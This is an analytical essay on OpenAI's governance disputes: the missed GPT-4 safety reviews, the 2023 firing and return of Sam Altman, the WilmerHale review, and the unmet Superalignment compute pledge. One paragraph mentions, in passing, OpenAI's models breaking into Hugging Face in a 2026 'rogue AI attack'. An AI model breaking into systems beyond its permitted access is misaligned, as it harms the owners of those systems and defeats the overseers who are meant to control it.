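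The degree of danger is also unclear. Published accounts call the enhancements controversial without explaining what they did, so the two without approval may have been minor. The episode was still serious for the board because the directors had been given specific but incorrect information about a safety check. They now had reason to check Altman's next assurance for themselves, and a later dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the panel's review added to their doubts.

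### A test in India

At about the same time, Microsoft began testing a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the incident at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

By late November 2022, more than two months before Bing's chatbot launched in the West, some users were reporting problems with the chatbot on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Futurism found. Microsoft did not initially disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. It also did not mention the test in its 2023 submission to the UK government, where it wrote that it had used the joint review process for GPT-4. That statement may well be accurate,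 since the panel could have reviewed the model later, but it omits that some members of the public had used GPT-4 first.

OpenAI's outside directors heard about the missing approval by chance when, in Hagey's account, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and brought it up. The information was secondhand but specific enough to check with the panel. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another factor in his dismissal.

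People who regard the missed review as serious disagree about the harm. Campbell testified that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi argued that the release plausibly had permanent effects, because material from it entered the data used to train later AI models. That claim is hard to verify, and it applies to almost any chatbot whose conversations end up online. Campbell's argument is stronger because it does not depend on the release having caused damage. If staff can skip a review whenever a model seems harmless, they will also skip it when they wrongly believe a model is harmless.

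The evidence supports the claim that Altman did not tell the directors about the missed review, but none of these accounts describes him telling them that the panel had approved the Indian test. If Microsoft's staff thought a limited trial did not count as a release, a misunderstanding could explain part of what happened. That would be a weak excuse, because the review rules covered a model's first release as well as its use in products, and the testers in India were ordinary users of a search engine. But Microsoft ran the test, so the case against Altman depends on when he learned that the panel had not approved it. Once he knew, he had a clear reason to tell the directors, because the missed review showed that the company's main safeguard had failed.

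### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on the 2024 podcast. She repeated the account under oath in testimony played at the trial, saying she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman and two other OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were also on the board.

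Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is close to Musk and has several children with him, so a juror might have discounted her view of Altman. But her account of the launch matches those of Toner and McCauley, and OpenAI has not challenged it in its replies.

OpenAI has argued that the launch of ChatGPT was less important than it later appeared. In 2024, members of the new board pointed out that the company had released it as a research project, to learn how useful its models were in conversation. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On this view, the executives were adding a new interface to an existing model, and few boards expect advance notice of that. The argument has some force, since the launch became important only when the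 public took to ChatGPT.

OpenAI did give Microsoft a few weeks' notice before public testing of ChatGPT began, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Business Standard. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. The notice shows that OpenAI's executives thought the launch important enough to discuss outside the company, and they could easily have emailed the directors as well. It doesn't prove that they hid the launch from the directors, because Microsoft, as a commercial partner with a competing product, had a practical need for the information.

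This was also an omission. Altman did not deny to the directors that a launch was coming, and there is no sign that the two sides understood the same words differently. Whether he should have told them is still disputed. Directors leave many product decisions to managers, and no one has pointed to an OpenAI rule that required him to notify the board of this one. Toner still drew a broad conclusion from the launch. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said she was used to the board not being very informed, and that this led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role." The launch alone is weak evidence of his motives. It is stronger evidence that the board had no reliable way to learn about releases, and the directors were partly responsible for that.

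### Who owned the Startup Fund

Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although its name suggested that it belonged to OpenAI. The fund had $175 million and invested in young companies that used AI.

Toner testified, in the deposition extracts that Heath published, that founders and investors at a dinner had asked Adam D'Angelo, another director, how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest. D'Angelo then emailed the board and some executives, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They were already concerned that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering help that might not benefit OpenAI's own investors. They now also had to consider the position of Altman, who had presented himself as an independent director.

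Toner said in 2024 that Altman had failed to disclose the fund while "constantly claiming to be an independent board member," Fast Company Middle East reported. Altman was the chief executive, but Toner explained that OpenAI considered directors independent if they had no financial interest in the company, and he held no equity in it.

Altman answered this complaint in more detail than the others. He testified that he had never received any money from the fund and had only temporarily been its general partner, the party that legally controls an investment fund. According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial, he said he took the position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else on the team would have had "adverse tax consequences."

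His explanation and Toner's complaint can both be true. Someone who takes no money from a fund can still control it and influence which companies receive investments and help. Altman's claim to be independent was false if owning the fund counted as a financial interest in OpenAI. If the term covered only shares in OpenAI, he may have believed that he still qualified, and the two sides may have understood "independent" differently. The tax problem may explain why the fund was in Altman's name, but it does not explain why he had not told the board. That failure is easier to judge, because OpenAI had promised in its charter to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and the directors could not assess a conflict they did not know about.

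## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In the fall of 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Three were executives: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent. If all six voted, the independent directors could remove Altman only with Sutskever's support.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the firing. He had made no plans because he thought it was not feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." Several directors then left in quick succession, for different reasons, which changed the balance of the board.

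### The memo and where it came from

Robertson and colleagues reported Toner's testimony that the case against Altman began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever later spoke with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

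Accounts differ on how long Sutskever spent collecting evidence for the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes about a year, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* refers to months. In the deposition, the year was how long Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal. He also said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023 before these talks, so the memo itself more likely took months.

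Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman. The secrecy protected the directors' discussions but prevented them from asking either man for an explanation.

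Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had been unhappy with Altman for some time and had told him so. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated September 30, 2022, which Murati apparently shared with Altman. In it she complained of "constant panic" about projects and people, and of priorities that kept changing. She also wrote that Altman would tell her a team was failing while also saying he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong.

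That document is useful evidence because Murati wrote it more than a year before the firing, when she had no dismissal to justify. But it is mostly about poor management, and Murati later testified that her concerns were "completely management related." She also testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). An executive can make such complaints to get her boss to change without wanting the board to fire him, which partly explains the directors' later trouble with Murati.

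### How the directors checked the memo

At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever where individual claims had come from. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran before OpenAI, pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. The independent directors then read the allegation in Sutskever's account, and he had not asked Lightcap whether it was true.

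Sutskever had also not spoken to Jason Kwon, whose opinion he cited in a passage about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who Murati said was present at her meetings with Altman. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

In the memo, Sutskever had suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and did not remember discussing it with other directors. The independent directors could have made inquiries without telling him. But Toner's testimony also suggests that the investigation was narrow. According to Robertson and colleagues' live coverage of her testimony, the board did not hear from Altman or Brockman before acting and did not pull their personnel files.

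Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He still thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation."

Sutskever's admissions weaken the memo but don't make it worthless. Some of the screenshots showed messages written at the time, including texts between Altman and Brockman, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Sutskever also had firsthand knowledge of one episode, in which he said Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors also spoke with Murati themselves rather than relying only on Sutskever's version of her complaints, and Toner testified that these conversations were "a significant factor" in the decision. But they didn't have a second witness for much of what Murati had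 told them, or Altman's answer to it.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to AI safety favorably with OpenAI's. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Altman was furious. Toner said that he then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, while the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

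Robertson and colleagues reported the allegation from the trial that Altman told Sutskever another board member had suggested Toner should resign. That board member, presumably McCauley, the only other woman on the board, said she had never suggested this.

Altman had some grounds for objecting to the paper. Directors owe loyalty to the organization they oversee, and a director who publicly praises a competitor's safety work can make it harder for the company to recruit staff or win customers. Sutskever thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

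The directors had better evidence of what Altman told Sutskever than they had for much of the memo. Sutskever had heard the statement himself, and McCauley knew what she had said, so they could compare the two accounts without relying on an employee or a missing document. McCauley might still have made a milder remark that Altman misread or exaggerated. But even an honest exaggeration would have been a serious matter for the directors, because Altman would have been misreporting one director's views to another while trying to remove a third.

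The dispute also gave the directors who wanted to dismiss Altman a reason to move quickly. They held four of the six seats, the minimum for a majority if everyone voted. If Toner had resigned and a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. Toner also had a personal stake in the vote, because Altman wanted her off the board.

### From the firing to the staff letter

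On Thursday, November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day. He testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they refused to explain further. According to Robertson and colleagues' account of his testimony, he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it.

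OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process" by the board. The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. The announcement did not mention the GPT-4 approvals, the Startup Fund or any other incident. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain an executive. Brockman announced that evening that he was leaving, and three others, including Pachocki, also left, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

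Because the directors gave so little detail, employees and the public had to guess why they had fired Altman. One popular theory, which Toner later denied, was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Sutskever had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to "feel strongly either way." McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That account is secondhand, but the directors were certainly not persuading employees.

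In a meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no.

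Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him while looking for his replacement. By Sunday evening they had chosen Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to take over from Murati. They issued a second statement, calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

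By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. Field reported that the two exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So the directors were willing to explain themselves in private, at least to Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence.

On Monday, November 20, employees threatened to quit and join Altman and Brockman at a new Microsoft subsidiary. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral put the number that day at nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 staff. More than 750 people eventually signed the letter. They wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work." They also complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. Murati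 was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

The employees' letter is strong evidence that the board had lost the staff's confidence, but weaker evidence about whether Altman had misled the directors. Few of the signers could have known what he had told the board, and the directors had given them no facts to weigh against his popularity. Employees with OpenAI shares also had a financial reason to want the company to survive.

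### Pressure from Microsoft

The directors had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor before firing Altman. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied the computing power its models needed, but had no vote on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. Robertson and colleagues reported his testimony that talk of a new company had worried him and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology."

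Nadella's offer greatly reduced the risk for employees who threatened to resign, because they could keep working together under the same leader at a company with enough computing power. It also gave Microsoft influence over who would sit on OpenAI's board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was seeking agreement on a new "configuration," and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. On Monday morning Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign." She also urged Nadella to make a public statement of support to keep researchers from leaving for Google DeepMind or Musk's company.

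Toner felt pressure from inside OpenAI as well. In her first interview after the events, she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back, according to Fortune (2023).

### The talks with Anthropic

That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and governance. Reuters reported at the time that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and potentially combining the companies, and that he declined both. In *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, Palazzolo described the merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job.

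Sutskever gave a different account under oath. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but he remembered the proposal as Anthropic's. He described a call on which Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an Anthropic founder, expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all.

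After the deposition became public, Toner wrote in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quotes that she had not made the call happen, and she disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. At the trial, she described the Anthropic option as "worth considering among our set of difficult options." Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have mistaken a willingness to consider it for support. The Reuters report and his testimony are also compatible on how the talks ended, since Amodei could have been interested at first and declined once he saw the obstacles. They conflict on who made the proposal, and neither witness offered minutes or messages that would settle the question.

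Toner's critics could connect these talks with her October paper. Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections justify asking about a conflict of interest, but they are weak evidence that Toner voted to remove Altman for Anthropic's benefit. The talks began after the vote, and the other three directors had their own complaints about Altman.

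### The return

Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Rosie Campbell, the OpenAI safety employee who later testified about the test in India, was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

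### Was the board right to fire him?

The argument for the board starts with its reliance on the chief executive for information. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." If those doubts were justified, more meetings and more reports from Altman would not have helped, because the directors would have doubted the reports too.

The directors did not need to prove a single grave offense to fire Altman. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause." She said the board had taken so long to act because Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for each incident. Unlike a court, which would examine each allegation separately, an employer can reasonably consider several doubtful explanations together and decide that it no longer trusts the person giving them.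 The directors had experienced some of the incidents themselves, including the launch of ChatGPT and the dispute over Toner's resignation. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they had no financial reason to remove its chief executive at the height of its success.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported this view at the trial. He testified that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing a nonprofit's mission, and should not tolerate one who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that their version of the facts was true. Unlike his general point about the role of directors, his criticism of Altman depends on that assumption.

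The secrecy can also be defended. As a director, Altman would have taken part in any open discussion of his removal, and Sutskever feared that Altman would end that discussion. Altman's allies organized so quickly after the firing that this fear seems reasonable.

The argument against the board concerns how it made and carried out the decision. Sutskever, who had cast one of the four votes, testified that the process "was rushed" and that this was "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. He had reasons to avoid harming OpenAI's interests, since he still held a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he was also criticizing a process he had helped lead, and Toner's testimony about the missing steps supports his account.

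An experienced board might have hired outside lawyers to interview the people Sutskever named and to preserve the messages. It would have put specific allegations to Altman, even if only on the day of the dismissal, and recorded his answers. Altman could then have corrected any mistakes, and false or evasive answers would have given the directors better evidence. Instead, he was able to say years later that there had been "misunderstandings." The board had called its review "deliberative," but could not show employees that it had followed a fair process.

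The directors also chose an interim chief executive, Murati, who would not defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and had shown no interest in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, while Toner thought Murati had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself." The board and Murati were thus each waiting for the other to persuade the staff. The directors should have found out Murati's position before they announced her appointment.

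On the evidence, the directors had good reason to lose trust in Altman and were entitled to dismiss him for it. The case that they handled the dismissal badly is even stronger. Defenders can fairly say that interviews before the vote might have alerted Altman, but this reason for secrecy no longer applied by Friday afternoon, when he knew he had been fired. The directors could then have described at least the incidents they had witnessed themselves, without naming any employee.

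### Why the legal power to dismiss him failed

No one had the legal power to overrule the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders who could vote them out, and Microsoft's investment gave it no right to reinstate Altman. After Sutskever changed sides, the independent directors still held three of the four board seats. They could have refused to resign and kept Shear as interim CEO.

Had the directors stayed, they would have been in charge of a company with few employees. A board has authority over staff only as long as they choose to work there, and Microsoft had offered OpenAI's employees jobs. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." He was referring to the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on and the Microsoft products built on those models, and he testified that he wanted to reassure customers. Shivon Zilis, who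 had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, took the phrase to mean complete control. That overstates Microsoft's power, since it could not order the directors to resign, but it could continue much of OpenAI's work without them.

This gave the directors a strong reason to back down, even if they cared only about safety. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led the same researchers inside an ordinary commercial company, outside any nonprofit board's control. Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission would have been stronger if the company's collapse would have stopped the work.

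In 2024 Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner). Money was clearly part of the explanation, but Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter calling for Altman's return even though both had worried about his conduct. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. Better evidence might not have persuaded Microsoft, but the directors only needed enough senior staff to stay to keep the company running, and they gave those people almost nothing to defend the firing with.

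The directors' legal position still gave them bargaining power, because Altman could return most quickly if they agreed to it. He did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an inquiry into the events that led to his dismissal.

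## OpenAI in 2024: the law-firm review, the computing pledge and the exit agreements

The inquiry that Altman agreed to when he returned was the first formal examination of the old board's complaints about him. A law firm conducted it in private, and OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary in March 2024. In May, current and former staff accused the company of breaking a public promise to give safety researchers a fifth of its computing power. That month, leaked documents showed that employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company.

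### The WilmerHale review

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Taylor announced in an update (OpenAI, 2023). The firm began work on December 8, 2023. According to OpenAI, its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents over the next three months and conducted "dozens of interviews" with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses.

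WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The firm attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust," not to concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It found that the board's public statement of November 17 had accurately set out its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

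That last phrase means only that the directors did not have to fire him. A board can keep a chief executive even if he has misled it. Some of the press treated the finding as an acquittal, as in the Bloomberg Law headline *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). The article itself reported more narrowly that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired."

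WilmerHale's finding about the November 17 statement is also narrow. The firm confirmed that the directors removed Altman for the reason they gave, that he had not been consistently candid with them, but OpenAI did not disclose in its summary whether the lawyers thought this accusation was true. In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from.

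The finding on product safety does not settle whether Altman misreported the GPT-4 approvals to the board. WilmerHale may have compared his statement with the safety panel's records, which would have been the most useful check, but the summary does not show whether it did.

Taylor and Summers recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board did so and gave Altman back his seat. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

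The board announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy. Some of these changes addressed the old directors' complaints. A stricter conflicts policy might have brought Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund to the board's attention earlier, and with a hotline an employee would not have to stop a director in a hallway to report a missed safety review. However, the announced changes did not require management to send directors the safety panel's decisions, so the directors still depended on Altman for the kind of information that had caused the dispute over GPT-4.

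### Why OpenAI published only a summary

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for publishing only a summary. It is unclear whether a full written report exists. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted one, and O'Brien and Hadero wrote in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* that OpenAI had not released "the full report." But OpenAI mentioned only that WilmerHale had briefed the two directors several times. Lawyers sometimes deliver findings orally, which leaves opponents in a lawsuit with fewer documents to demand.

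OpenAI most likely withheld the full report because of legal risk. US law generally lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, but a client that discloses some of them may lose protection for the rest. Musk had already sued OpenAI when the review ended, and a full report would have pointed his lawyers to the witnesses and documents. Employees also speak more freely about their chief executive when they expect their comments to stay private. These are good reasons to withhold interview notes but weaker reasons to withhold the conclusions on each allegation, which OpenAI could have published without naming any employee.

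Toner and McCauley responded on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement that O'Brien and Hadero quoted, they said they had told WilmerHale's investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." The public summary contains neither this accusation nor the lawyers' view of it. Taylor told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman."

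The two sides resumed the argument in the *Economist* that May. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal. They thought that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept these claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given ample input to the review, and they regretted that Toner kept revisiting matters the review had thoroughly examined. They added that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming."

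The new directors' experience of Altman is relevant to whether he should have kept his job in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what he told an earlier board in 2022. An executive who has just been dismissed has good reason to be careful with the next board. Readers also could not judge how thoroughly WilmerHale had examined Toner's complaints, because OpenAI had not published the firm's findings on them.

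Taylor and Summers were also in an awkward position, because they had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back and now had to advise on whether bringing him back had been right. A damning answer would have reopened a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff. O'Brien and Hadero noted that Taylor's startup, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. But D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and had firsthand knowledge of several of the incidents, and Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. D'Angelo's support is probably the best public evidence that the review found nothing disastrous, although he might have still distrusted Altman and backed him because the alternative seemed worse. Summers resigned as a director in November 2025 after US lawmakers released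 his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

Some companies do publish their investigations. WorldCom, a US telephone company, went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. The next year it released a long report in which a committee of its directors described what named executives had done. The committee's lawyers came from Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which later became part of WilmerHale. But WorldCom had little reason to protect the executives most to blame, who had already left, while the subject of OpenAI's review was still running the company.

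OpenAI was more open about a technical failure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published the findings of its internal investigation and two outside research firms published their own reports. Forlini still found gaps in the company's disclosures, but outsiders could compare three accounts of the event.

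In a private review, lawyers with access to a company's files can reconstruct who knew what and when, and can advise the directors who hired them on whether a board had the power to act as it did. OpenAI's review also gave Taylor and his colleagues the legal protection directors get when they rely in good faith on an outside adviser. But a law firm cannot compel outsiders to talk or put anyone under oath, and nobody cross-examines its witnesses. Its client sets the scope and decides what to publish. The public therefore learned that the new directors were satisfied with Altman, but did not see the evidence they relied on.

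### Twenty percent of what?

On July 5, 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher at the company. The team was to work out how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer such a system or prevent it "from going rogue." According to the South China Morning Post, the team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it at enormous scale. This would require a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

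OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The amount depended on what "secured to date" meant. OpenAI might have meant only the chips it was using in July 2023, or also capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. Either way, "to date" excluded everything it would buy later, a severe limit for a company growing so fast. That limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left out "to date," so its version could be read as covering all the compute OpenAI would secure over the four years. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute."

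The schedule was just as vague. According to a source cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. OpenAI also did not clearly reserve the compute for this team. Its announcement, as quoted by AIwire, included the line "we expect many teams to contribute," so the company could have counted other teams' alignment work toward the pledge.

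An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A company makes the same promise when it has 10,000 chips running and another 10,000 on order, due to arrive a year later. It keeps buying, and runs 10,000 chips in the first year, 20,000 in the second, 40,000 in the third and 80,000 in the fourth. Over the four years it uses 150,000 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip running for a year).

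| What the company takes 20% of | Team's chips in year 1 | Team's chips in year 4 | Team's total in chip-years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's use of the chips already running, spread over four years | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| The chips already running, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| The chips running or on order, every year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 | 9.3% |
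| All the company's chips, every year | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 20% |

The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much as the least generous one. Most people who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" probably assumed the reading in the bottom row, which the words "to date" rule out. Under the reading in the top row, the company could give the team 100 chips in each of the first three years and 1,700 in the fourth. It could then claim for three years to be keeping its promise while the researchers had almost nothing to work with.

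### What the Superalignment team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the sources said leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

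The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean they did not begin as a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

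OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On May 17 Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

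OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model." They described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. That approach is defensible, and some safety researchers would prefer it. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the complaint about compute, because it gave no figure for what the team had received.

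The evidence is strong that the team got much less compute than its members expected. Several people told Kahn the same thing, and Leike, who had led the team, gave a similar account under his own name. It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise as written. None of the sources gave a number, most had worked on or near the team and may have sympathized with it, and more than three of the four years remained. But the more forgiving readings became much less plausible once OpenAI disbanded the team. To keep the promise after that, it would have had to give the compute to alignment work elsewhere in the company, and it did not publicly say it had.

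Nobody outside OpenAI could have enforced the pledge. A researcher who turned down another job to join the team might have claimed promissory estoppel, but courts enforce only definite promises, and this one had at least four meanings. The directors were better placed because they could have asked management for the quarterly compute budgets, which were drawn up at the time, and compared the team's share with 20% without any knowledge of AI. OpenAI could have made the promise easy to check by stating how many chips it would provide, to which team and from what date.

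### The exit agreements

Most of Kahn's sources had a financial reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after an agreed period of work. A few years' equity could be worth millions of dollars.

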